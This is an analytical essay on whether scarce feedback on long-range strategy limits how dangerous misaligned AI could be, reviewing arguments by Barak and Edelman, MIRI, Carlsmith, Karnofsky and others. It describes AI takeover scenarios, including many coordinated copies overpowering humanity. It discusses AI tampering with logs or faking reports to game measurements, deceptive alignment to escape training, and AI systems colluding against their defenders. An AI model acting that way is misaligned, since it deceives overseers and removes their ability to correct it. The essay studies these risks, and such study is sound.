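# Whether weak feedback on strategic skill makes misaligned AI less dangerous

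## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some AI researchers think that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might turn out to be a poor strategist. The outcome people fear most from such a system is a takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The reason for hope is that AI systems improve fastest at tasks where they get quick, clear feedback on their mistakes, and they get very little such feedback on long-range plans against opponents who fight back.

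An AI system gets faster and clearer feedback on a code change than a head of government gets on a decision to start a war. When the system changes a line of code to fix a bug and runs the project's tests, a test may fail within seconds, with an error message that points to the problem. The system can then try again, dozens of times an hour if necessary. The head of government can make the decision only once. Its results emerge over years and are hard to separate from the effects of allies, elections and luck, and nobody can rerun those years with the other choice. Soldiers also get few chances to learn from practice. *Mastery of Military History…* (2017), a blog post on why officers should read history, cites Michael Howard's observation that their profession, unlike other enduring ones, is intermittent, so they study old wars much as lawyers study old cases.

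The difference is feedback, meaning information about how well an action worked that the actor can use to do better next time. The horizon is the time, or the number of steps, between a decision and the result that lets anyone judge it. Fixing the bug has a short horizon and is a checkable task, meaning that somebody can judge the result quickly and reliably. Deciding on the war takes strategic skill, the ability to choose and adapt plans, including plans to influence people, over a long horizon against others who respond. Strategic unreliability is a tendency to make serious errors in such plans, even while carrying out each step well.

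### How training corrects an AI system

A current AI model is a network with a vast number of adjustable connection strengths, called weights. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international panel of experts, divides training into stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. A language model usually learns to predict the next piece of text, so the text itself supplies the right answer. Post-training then steers the model towards useful behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something and receives a reward or a penalty. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, for work such as mathematics and code, from an automatic check.

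*Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for long tasks, defines the automatic version. The agent, an AI system that acts in an environment, receives a task $x$ and produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of its actions and what it observed after each one. A checking program then assigns a reward $R(x,\tau)$ of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Training adjusts the agent's weights to raise the average reward.

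A common training method lets the agent attempt one task several times and compares the attempts, so that the agent becomes more likely to act as it did in the better ones. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the agent learns nothing from that task. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand tries on average, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds is $1-(1-0.001)^{16}$, about 1.6%. Developers can compensate for this in coding by running the task again on more machines, but they can't rerun a real war.

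The length of a trajectory adds a second difficulty. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) points out that a reward at the end of a long trajectory does not show which steps helped and which caused the failure, and it cites work on this problem going back to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

Weak feedback can hold back training even in programming. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do command-line jobs of up to 300 or more steps, such as searching hundreds of code changes for the one that introduced a fault and then repairing it. Their first run used a pass/fail reward, which gave them "one bit per trajectory", while each batch of attempts took hundreds of machine-hours. That run never beat the model they had started from. They then rewarded each attempt by how many individual checks it passed, and the score on 89 held-out tasks rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The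 successful run also used their own carefully filtered set of 15,000 tasks, which may explain part of the gain. Still, pass/fail feedback alone failed to improve the model, even though success in these jobs is far easier to check than in politics or war.

Many tasks are harder to check than software but easier to check than war strategy, and developers are trying to find ways to train AI on more of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns a request into a checklist, has a language model score each item, and trains on the resulting partial credit. This improved results on a test of instruction-following by up to 11.1 points, but it sometimes rewarded incomplete answers. Developers still need human judgement for subjective matters, which is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats automatic checks as a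 complement to it. A human rater can tell whether a five-year plan reads well, but it takes five years to find out whether the plan works.

### What reality corrects

The best-known claim about uneven correction comes from two pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI. They argue that reality corrects an AI's beliefs but not its values. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions. The error shows up in training, and an update to the weights fixes it. But an AI could have a goal that produces good behaviour in every training case and terrible behaviour elsewhere, and no failed prediction would reveal the problem.

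In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares describes good thinking as a well into which many kinds of training slide, because very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. What the AI uses that thinking for is a "free parameter", and no comparable well pulls it towards the aims people would choose. Yudkowsky and Soares both conclude that capability will spread further beyond training conditions than good aims will. They also don't expect a smarter AI to repair its own values. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer that it will fix whatever it considers a flaw, judging by the values it already has.

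*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* argues that an AI trained to believe in a flat Earth would keep running into contrary evidence, because the Earth's roundness shows in "a thousand facets of reality". It extends this point from beliefs to plans. An AI with some defect in its ability to reach goals would keep running into obstacles, and its general skill at noticing and getting round obstacles would eventually let it work round the defect too.

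The line between beliefs and values is blurrier in practice than this suggests. Developers choose what to reward, and if they reward considerate behaviour across many examples, training does penalise the alternatives. Soares also relies heavily on human evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who invented condoms. Evolution is an odd model for AI training because it changed genomes slowly, while nearly everything an animal had learned was lost when it died, until culture let people pass their learning on. AI developers have no reason to copy that arrangement. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision the AI would have, though its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

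If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that capability grows through feedback from reality, it should grow unevenly, because feedback on a bad line of code comes within a second and feedback on a bad grand strategy comes once in a generation, if at all. Yudkowsky grants part of this in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that where a million practice runs would be too expensive, an AI can succeed only if its skills generalize far beyond its training, and that nobody gets "1000 failed tries" at a world-changing act. But he expects sufficiently capable systems to have skills that generalize that far. The hopeful argument depends on strategic skills mostly failing to do so.

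### The hopeful argument

Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Strategic skill gets little correction. Horizons are long, the decisions that matter most come once, and opponents change their behaviour in response.
2. Skills that get little correction stay weak, however good the system becomes at checkable tasks.
3. A takeover needs strategic skill. The AI would have to hide its aims, win people over or neutralize them, and steer a long plan past human defenders: the developers, companies, governments and publics who would resist, with whatever AI tools they trust.
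4. So misaligned AI is less dangerous than its skill at checkable tasks would suggest.

The main source is an essay by Barak and Edelman, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), which separates work that people can judge on its own merits from strategy that they can judge only after carrying it out. The conclusion is only that misaligned AI is less dangerous than an imaginary AI whose strategic skill keeps pace with its programming skill, so the remaining danger could be large even if the argument is entirely right.

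Premise 1 would fail if developers found good enough substitutes for reality, such as checklists, simulated companies or war games. Premise 2 could fail even if premise 1 held, if strategic skill developed as a by-product of skill at other things, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) treats solving problems over a long horizon as "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. On that view, an AI too weak to carry out long plans would also be less inclined to pursue distant goals, but this reassurance would be temporary because both weaknesses would disappear together. MIRI also warns that the first AI systems to deceive their evaluators do it badly, so observers may dismiss the behaviour too soon.

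Premise 3 looks weaker when compared with lists of the abilities that worry people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the case for concern into six steps, each conditional on the ones before, and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, later raising it to more than 10%. The hopeful argument bears mostly on the fifth step, from AI systems that seek power and do great damage to AI systems that permanently disempower nearly everybody. Carlsmith's list of abilities that confer power includes persuasion and business, military and political strategy. But it also includes science and engineering, and an AI needs to beat the best humans at only some set of these tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) picks out deception, programming and long-term planning from the literature, and programming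 is among the easiest kinds of work to check. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much power an AI could gain through the checkable abilities alone. They might be enough to give it a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder could take control with little risk of failure.

### Weak compared with whom

There is a gap between premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 is about absolute skill, meaning how well a strategist copes with the problem itself: how often its forecasts come true and its plans survive. Success in a conflict depends on relative skill, meaning skill compared with that of the opponent. Chess ratings make the difference easy to see. If the attacker has rating $a$ and the defender rating $d$, the attacker's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

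$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(d-a)/400}}.$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings. Two equally rated players have even chances whether they are beginners or grandmasters, and a player rated 200 points higher has an expected score of about 0.76 at any level.

Scarce feedback handicaps human leaders too. Few have started more than one or two wars, and none could see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If premises 1 and 2 hold for humans as well as AI, they lower the skill of both sides and may not change the odds. The argument also needs a reason why AI learns strategy worse than people do from the same limited evidence, or why no strategist can get far ahead of another.

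Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reason of the latter kind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think chance accounts for much of the outcome and that people already perform close to the limit. This argument doesn't depend on feedback, because such a limit would leave AI little room to outperform people however good its feedback was. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes both predictions.

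The chess comparison favors the argument in one respect, because both players start with the same pieces. In a real conflict, an AI might have speed and thousands of copies of itself, while the defenders might have the power stations, the police and the off switch. Absolute skill also still matters, because some of the tasks a takeover requires involve no opponent. Even after beating every human defender, an AI would have to keep electricity and chip factories running, and the defenders' lack of skill wouldn't make that easier.

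### Counting the harm

To see what the argument buys, it helps to split expected harm into parts:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{attempt})\times\big[P(\text{success})\times L_S + P(\text{failure})\times L_F\big] + H_0$$

Here $P(\text{attempt})$ is the chance that misaligned AI tries to take over. $P(\text{success})$ and $P(\text{failure})$ are the chances that an attempt succeeds or fails, so they add up to 1. $L_S$ and $L_F$ are the losses from a successful and a failed attempt, and $H_0$ is the harm misaligned AI does without attempting a takeover, for instance by quietly sabotaging research.

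The three premises all concern $P(\text{success})$. If nothing else changes, lowering that probability reduces expected harm by the size of the drop times $P(\text{attempt})\times(L_S-L_F)$, so the benefit shrinks as failed attempts become more destructive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attempt is 10%, the loss is 100 if it succeeds and 5 if it fails, and $H_0$ is 1. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success, expected harm is 6.25. Lowering that chance to 5% reduces expected harm to about 2, roughly a third of what it was. If a failed attempt instead causes a loss of 50, because it involves a war or an engineered disease, the same improvement reduces expected harm only from 8.5 to 6.25.

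$P(\text{attempt})$ may also rise or fall, depending on the AI's self-assessment, which is its estimate of its abilities and its chance of success. An AI that knows it is a poor strategist has a reason to wait, but one that overrates itself may try anyway. In the first version of the example, where each failure counts as a loss of 5, attempts would have to become more than five times as likely to cancel the benefit of the lower odds of success. A failed attempt could also make a later one less likely by serving as a warning shot, a visible, survivable incident that shows people a danger before a larger incident occurs.

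| Claim | Term affected | Effect on that term |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets little correction in strategy and stays weak at it (premises 1 and 2) | $P(\text{success})$ | Lower, provided the AI is weak relative to its opponents |
| A takeover needs strategic skill (premise 3) | $P(\text{success})$ | Sets how much that weakness matters |
| Strategic skill carries over from checkable tasks | $P(\text{success})$ | Higher again |
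| Modest strategic skill is enough, given strong technical skill | $P(\text{success})$ | Higher again |
| Human defenders are poor strategists too | $P(\text{success})$ | Higher again |
| The AI knows it is unreliable | $P(\text{attempt})$ | Lower, or the attempt comes later |
| The AI overrates itself | $P(\text{attempt})$ | Higher, with most attempts failing |
| Failed attempts are very destructive | $L_F$ | Higher |
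| A warning shot leads to better defences | $P(\text{attempt})$ and $P(\text{success})$, later on | Lower |
| Misaligned AI does damage without trying to take over | $H_0$ | Higher |

The premises give no reason to expect a lower $H_0$, and strategic unreliability could raise it. For example, a government that takes advice on a crisis from an AI system with poor strategic judgement can end up in a war that was neither the government's aim nor the system's.

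## Theory: why long-range strategy is hard to learn

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue for premises 1 and 2 while assuming that AI will one day far outperform today's humans across many fields, and that somebody may build a system able to carry out plans lasting years. They deny only that such a system would have much of an advantage over people who use more limited AI as a tool.

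Their essay combines two distinct claims. The first is that long-range strategy is hard to learn because the training signal fades as the horizon grows. The second is that there is little more to learn, because the future soon becomes so unpredictable that even a perfect strategist could barely beat a sensible person. If only the first is true, AI may lag behind people for a while, but better training methods could let it catch up and then far surpass them. If there is little more to learn, AI might catch up quickly but couldn't get far ahead, however good the training became.

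### The AI CEO and the AI advisor

Barak and Edelman sort AI systems by their goals. They say an agent has goal X if trying to achieve X is the simplest explanation, in hindsight, of everything it did. A goal is long-term if it requires planning on the scale of a world takeover, over long periods and with many other agents involved. Maximizing a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, while winning a game of chess or picking shares to maximize next week's return is a short-term one. A system with short-term goals can still act in the world, for instance by driving a car.

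This distinction matters because a misaligned AI would face people who also have AI. Barak and Edelman argue that a takeover would require powerful AIs with long-term goals not only to exist but also to dominate in several key domains, so that a country or company using only short-term AI would fall badly behind.

They imagine a competition between two firms. A human chief executive runs one with the help of AI engineers and advisors, and AI runs the other entirely. In the first firm, an AI advisor might simulate the effects of a decision and recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can follow that reasoning and check later whether market share went up. An AI chief executive would choose a strategy that nobody could check along the way, much as a chess engine gives up its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply. The only full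 explanation would be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, and the firm would benefit only if it followed the plan to the end.

Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans work in a world as messy as business, or that a sensible board would trust one. They accept that an AI might have superhuman intuition it couldn't explain, but in 2022 they saw no evidence of this in deep learning's successes. Researchers have since tested the idea more directly by putting AI agents in charge of simulated companies.

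Chess is an awkward precedent for the idea that humans add something when they team up with AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, humans paired with chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone. But Barak and Edelman note that nobody seems to have held a major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess, and the jump in engine strength that came with it. Presumably the human partner was no longer needed. Their argument requires running a company or a country to differ from chess in this respect.

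Two people who commented on the essay also doubted that short-term AI would serve the defenders so well. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that somebody has to specify what the defenders' systems should achieve, which is often hard. Barak answered that hacking, at least, is well specified, because people catalogue security flaws and can check whether an attack works. Kosoy accepted that hacking was a poor example but asked how anyone would verify that a country's protection against biological attack was foolproof. Paul Christiano warned that if misalignment is widespread, the AI systems that people rely on for protection may join the other side.

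### A signal that fades with the horizon

The mathematical part of the essay concerns reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after completing $H$ steps, and that one bad step leads to a dead end. If the agent avoids a dead end with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the others, its chance of reaching the reward is

$$P(\text{reward}) = p^{H}.$$

With a per-step success probability of $p = 0.95$, the agent completes 10 steps 60% of the time and 100 steps 0.6% of the time. For 500 steps, the chance is about 7 in a trillion, so the agent would need about 140 billion attempts, on average, to see its first success. Barak and Edelman conclude that the learning signal may shrink exponentially with the horizon. If developers compare attempts in batches of sixteen, only about 9% of batches on the 100-step task contain a success.

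These figures are very sensitive to $p$. An agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time at $p = 0.99$ and 90% of the time at $p = 0.999$. When $p$ is close to 1, the chance of success is roughly $e^{-H(1-p)}$, so an agent that makes a tenth as many fatal mistakes can learn from tasks about ten times as long. Recovering from mistakes has the same effect. If an agent with $p = 0.95$ learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 200 is fatal, and it completes 100 steps 61% of the time.

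So an AI that has learned useful habits elsewhere may be able to learn from tasks that would teach a beginner nothing. A language model trained on accounts of thousands of negotiations doesn't start by negotiating at random, so its early attempts may succeed often enough for training to improve them, even though it was never trained to negotiate.

### Milestones and second chances

Developers can also strengthen the signal by changing the task. Suppose they divide the 100 steps into ten stages of ten steps and reward the agent at the end of each stage. The agent now earns a reward in 60% of its attempts instead of 0.6%. As it gets better at the first stage, more attempts reach the second, and so on. OpenAI used this approach to train a system to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, which takes an expert human about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The player has to collect 11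 other items in sequence, and the system got a reward for each.

Restarts can help even more. Without them, the expected number of steps an agent must take before it first completes the whole task is

$$\frac{p^{-H}-1}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.95$ and $H = 100$, this comes to about 3,360 steps. If the agent can save its position after every ten steps and return there when it fails, the expected total is 134. For a task of 500 steps, saving the position reduces the total from 2.7 trillion steps to 670. With these saves, the expected total grows in proportion to the horizon. Barak and Edelman recognize this, and give restarts as one reason for AlphaZero's success, because it could try a move, see where it led, then return and try another. Chess also has few legal moves at each turn, whereas a government or a company has countless options.

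An AI attempting a takeover cannot retry from the same starting point. The defenders may shut it down after its first failure. Even if it survives, they will have learned from the attempt and changed their defences, so its second attempt will be at a different problem. It could rehearse in a simulation, but that helps only to the extent that simulated generals, voters and engineers behave like real ones. Checking whether they do requires comparing the simulation with real conflicts, which are scarce.

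Real conflicts do offer milestones, such as towns captured or poll results, but these can mislead. A good plan that begins with a sacrifice looks bad by these measures, and a campaign heading for disaster can look excellent until the last month.

This creates a tension between the essay's two claims. In the discussion that followed, Barak argued that good business decisions should make measurable progress on something people understand, such as how fast a website loads. If such measures reliably predict long-term success, developers can use them as intermediate rewards, which makes strategy easier for AI to learn. If they are unreliable, strategy stays hard to learn, but a strategist who could judge long-term success without relying on them would have more to gain. Barak and Edelman can hold both claims only if the measures are good enough to guide people's decisions but not to train AI.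 That may be true in some fields, since a person can learn from a few examples where an AI in training needs thousands, but they don't show that it is true in general.

### What has changed since 2022

Some of the essay's assumptions about reinforcement learning are out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that most of the exciting advances in deep learning had come from elsewhere. By 2026, it was a regular part of training language models, and Yang, Shi and colleagues had used it on command-line tasks of 300 or more steps.

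The failure of the pass/fail run also supports the reasoning behind the exponential formula. The fading signal is a real obstacle, but developers have found ways around it wherever a computer can check the intermediate results.

Barak and Edelman's second assumption was that developers would train powerful systems on short spans of output, even if people later used those systems for long jobs. They illustrated this with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict one piece of text at a time. In principle, such a model could make its own text easy to predict by writing "blah" repeatedly. The first few repetitions would score badly, but after about ten, the next "blah" would be almost certain. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training never rewarded it for accepting a loss now in exchange for a gain later.

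Training on long trajectories does reward that exchange. An agent whose reward depends on the result of a 300-step job can learn to spend its first fifty steps on preparation that earns nothing by itself. The exchange ends with the job, so this training doesn't automatically give the agent goals that last for years. But the essay was reassuring partly because it expected powerful AI to have no training in sacrificing for later rewards, and developers now provide that training deliberately.

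The essay also plays down how much an AI could learn on the job. A worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or fragments of words) a year, while Barak and Edelman expected future systems to train on about a trillion. They equate this with 5 million years of work, though their own figures give 500,000. Either way, the amount of text is a poor measure of strategic experience. A trillion tokens might include every published memoir of the First World War, but all of those memoirs describe the same war.

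None of the newer work removes the obstacle that matters most for a takeover. By the essay's definition, repairing software is still a short-term goal, even if it takes 300 steps, because tests can check the result immediately. A checklist like the one from Dash, Clavier and colleagues can reward a strategic plan for considering how an opponent might respond, but it can't show how the opponent will respond.

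### How far ahead anyone can see

The case that there is little more to learn draws on chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences until they dominate what happens. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated the effect in pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. If the initial uncertainty is $\delta_0$, then after $n$ bounces it is

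$$\delta_n = 5^{n}\,\delta_0.$$

Twelve bounces multiply an error in the ball's starting position by about 244 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Measuring that position a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces, because each bounce multiplies the error by about five and $5^{4.3} \approx 1{,}000$.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of detailed weather forecasting at about ten days. Beyond that, averages for the time of year predict the weather better than a detailed model of the atmosphere. Barak and Edelman think that much of real life is similar, with sophisticated forecasters beating simple rules of thumb by a wide margin at short horizons, and the margin shrinking to nothing as the horizon grows. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises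 people to focus on questions of middling difficulty because effort is wasted on both the easy and the impossible ones. They don't claim that politics or business meets the formal definition of chaos, so for those fields the argument is an analogy. Tests that compare AI with human forecasters give better evidence of where the limit lies.

Chaos does rule out one kind of takeover story, in which an AI locked in a box says something to its guard that slightly changes the guard's tone of voice with the next person. This starts a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, exactly as the AI planned. No amount of intelligence would let anyone predict such a chain. AI Impacts makes the same point but corrects the essay on what follows from it. Even in a chaotic system, finding the best rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them may take a lot of skill. Chaos reduces the benefit of additional intelligence,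 so the gap between AI and humans is smaller than one might expect, but that is no reason to think it is close to zero.

A strategist may also be able to control a system it cannot predict. In a reply to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reader argues that a chaotic system is extremely sensitive only at certain points, so a player can focus on avoiding them. Good pinball players don't need to predict twelve bounces, because they catch the ball on a flipper before it bounces that many times, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers.

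A misaligned AI could likewise work in short stages and adjust its plan after each one, but it would have to keep watching the results and acting on them. AI Impacts notes that someone trying to steer the weather would have to adjust the inputs every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty. An AI that must intervene every day gives defenders more chances to notice it than one that can set a plan in motion and wait.

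### Growth and small advantages

Kosoy mainly objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The weather stays within limits and keeps returning to the same general pattern, so forecasters can use averages when they can't predict the details. Economic output and technology have long kept growing without settling into any such pattern. Physical limits must eventually stop this growth, but humanity is nowhere near them. A planner who seeks resources and better technology can therefore make progress over decades without predicting the details.

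Barak replied that the future consists of a trend and noise. A simple rule predicts the trend about as well as a complicated one, and nobody can predict the noise because it is chaotic. Barak added that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, citing theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Kosoy considered this suspect unless Barak could make it rigorous. In Kosoy's view, the world contains fast and slow processes, and the state a fast process settles into influences slower ones. A planner can start from the slow process it wants to influence and work backwards to the fast ones.

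Barak's reply works better for forecasting than for strategy. With a simple rule, anyone may be able to predict that an economy will grow by about 3% a year, but not who will own the new factories. Two companies can agree on every forecast and still end up in very different positions because one invested better.

Another commenter objected that forecasting accuracy was the wrong measure, because anyone who can place large bets needs only a slight edge. For example, an army that can predict the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might win a battle because of it.

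How much a slight edge is worth depends on how many times the strategist can use it. Suppose one side gains more from each decision on average, by an amount equal to a tenth of the typical swing due to luck (one standard deviation). If luck follows a bell curve and each decision is independent, that side's chance of being ahead after $n$ decisions is

$$\Phi\!\left(0.1\sqrt{n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better strategist is ahead 54% of the time after one decision, 84% after 100 and 98% after 400. Luck makes each result hard to predict, and yet over a long series the more skilful side nearly always wins.

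That weakens the claim that noise makes skill unimportant. But a long run of similar decisions also provides feedback, so AI could learn most easily in that situation. Investing and advertising look like this. A single attempt to seize power looks more like the case of $n = 1$, where a slight edge barely changes the odds. An AI that could build up its position through hundreds of small, ordinary transactions would get more practice, and its skill would improve its results more reliably.

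### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence from human careers, using figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the tests Swedish men took on entering the army.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
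| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The leaders score lower than the professionals, although most of the leaders earn more. Barak and Edelman expect AI's main advantage over people to be its ability to process large amounts of information quickly, which they think such tests roughly measure in humans. They argue that if this ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

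That standard is too demanding. Suppose boards chose the most suitable man in every thousand to run large companies. If suitability follows a normal distribution, those men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their average test score, in standard deviations, would be 3.4 multiplied by the correlation between scores and suitability, so an average score of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Scores would approach three standard deviations only if suitability depended almost entirely on what the test measures. With a correlation of 0.25, charisma, experience and family connections could matter a lot, but that doesn't mean cognitive ability is useless to a chief executive.

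Several critics made the same point without the arithmetic. Christiano called the CEO argument the weakest part of the essay, noting that boards choose imperfectly and that different kinds of cognitive ability don't always go together. High CEO pay might even suggest that small differences in CEOs' ability matter a great deal. AI Impacts observes that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would produce the same Swedish figures. In *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman agrees that the CEO argument might be the weakest in the article. The data also include nobody who thinks a thousand times faster than a human or can copy himself, so they can't show how much an AI would gain from those abilities.

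### Long-term aims from short-term training

Christiano agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI would probably be strongest at short, well-defined decisions, but he thought they had overlooked ways short-term training could produce AI with long-term aims. They had argued that a system trained on short tasks would reliably develop a long-term goal only if that goal helped it score well in training. Christiano described two ways it might help.

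The first starts with a company that uses AI to write software. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices. It would probably get better code by running it and measuring the results, such as how users respond in the first hour. But this also rewards the AI for interfering with the measurements, for example by tampering with logs or faking user reports. Suppose the company discovers some of this interference weeks later and trains the AI not to repeat it. The AI might learn to leave the measurements alone, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that somebody would eventually discover. To follow the second rule, it has to care about what people will find out weeks or months from now, so the company would have accidentally lengthened the AI's horizon.

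Edelman replied that companies would have to ignore the warning signs for this to go badly wrong. Interference would hurt the companies that used the AI, just as a dishonest employee or bad accounting would, so they would have good reason to deal with it. AI systems would also need to be extremely good at hiding what they had done, because even a few failures would alarm people. Christiano expected people to notice the problem but thought competition would push many companies towards the quick fix of penalizing whatever they caught. Christiano's rough guess was a 40% chance of significant trouble of this kind if developers kept using the methods of 2022.

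Christiano's other route is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training so that training won't change its goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to do this once it understood its situation. It would earn high rewards, and developers would struggle to tell it from an AI that simply wanted to do its tasks well. Christiano gave this about a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that resisted simple fixes. Edelman called this speculative but plausible, and suspected that much would depend on how developers designed the system. If they kept the part that represents the goal separate from the part that pursues it, they might be able to discourage long-term goals directly.

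Strategic skill could also come from short-term training. Christiano noted that language models learn by predicting the next word and still acquire a reasonable understanding of how events unfold over years. In an exchange with Edelman, another commenter imagined an AI that learns to write ten-year business plans by imitating human experts. It gets feedback within seconds, based on how closely its text matches theirs, without waiting to see how a plan turns out. Edelman thought this might be an interesting middle ground between short-term and long-term AI. Such imitation could plausibly bring an AI up to the experts' level, which weakens premise 2. Getting far beyond them is harder, because their plans contain mistakes, many of which would become apparent only after the ten years had passed.

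In Christiano's software example, expert-level planning would be enough for an AI to cause trouble. The AI is no better than humans at long-range planning, but it uses superhuman short-term skills, such as altering logs, to stop people from detecting and correcting what it does.

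## Theory: how much strategic skill a takeover would need

Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might require an AI to set up many companies to raise money, win political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories without anybody noticing. One participant in a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, thinks it would take even more skill. The participant argues that an agent could conquer the world only if it were close to the best in every relevant area, including engineering, research and running large organizations. No human is likely to manage that, and the participant doubts that an AI would either.

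The comparison with humans is weak, because a person has only one lifetime to practise, while an AI can train in many fields at once. Another participant pointed out that taking control of humans has a lot in common with running a multinational corporation, which people will probably want AI to do. In that case, developers will be working on the skills that AI will lack according to the hopeful argument.

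But a takeover might not require all these skills. An AI could make up for ordinary strategic skill with an enormous number of workers, or choose a plan simple enough to need little strategy.

### Many workers of ordinary ability

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity if enough of them worked together. There could be enough of them because training an AI costs far more than running it. Karnofsky considers a company that builds the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely, in about 2036. Using cost estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers that trained this AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

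The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so Karnofsky thinks their number could soon reach billions. The 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world* discusses numbers as high as tens or hundreds of billions, at which point machines would do most of the world's thinking.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Our latest work* that the world's hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, which may not last, it would grow a hundredfold in about three years.

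In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. But he also imagines them as more capable than any statesman, so his example assumes the strategic skill that they would lack according to the hopeful argument.

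Karnofsky's AI workers are less capable, but they too can plan as well as people do. His argument therefore shows, at most, that a takeover doesn't require superhuman strategy. It doesn't cover an AI that writes software better than any human but plans worse than most humans, which is the kind of AI the hopeful argument describes.

Waiting limits how much an AI gains from speed. Amodei notes that the physical world may slow his geniuses down. If half the time a project takes is spent waiting for factories, deliveries and other people's decisions, an AI that does everything else 100 times faster still needs 50.5% of the original time. If waiting takes up only a tenth of the project, the AI needs about 11%. So speed matters most for work done inside computers, where feedback is already quick, and it doesn't make scheduled events such as elections happen sooner. But it could matter a great deal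 in a crisis, because an AI with mediocre judgement might act several times before a government has finished its first meeting.

Having many copies also matters little unless they act together. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that they do, and that the AI systems people rely on for help join them. This is a large assumption, because it means the defenders' own AI systems are against them before the conflict starts. In the discussion of the essay he wrote with Edelman, Barak suggested that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would be just one more deceptive, power-seeking actor in a world that already has plenty. That description fits a single system or many systems with different aims, but not 300 million copies with the same aim.

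Karnofsky's argument may not need a huge number of AI copies. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of his post, finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that so many copies are critical to the conclusion. Small forces have also occasionally conquered large states. If the critique is right, where the copies are deployed matters more than how many there are. For example, a few thousand copies that run a country's power stations might be more dangerous than a hundred million that answer customer complaints.

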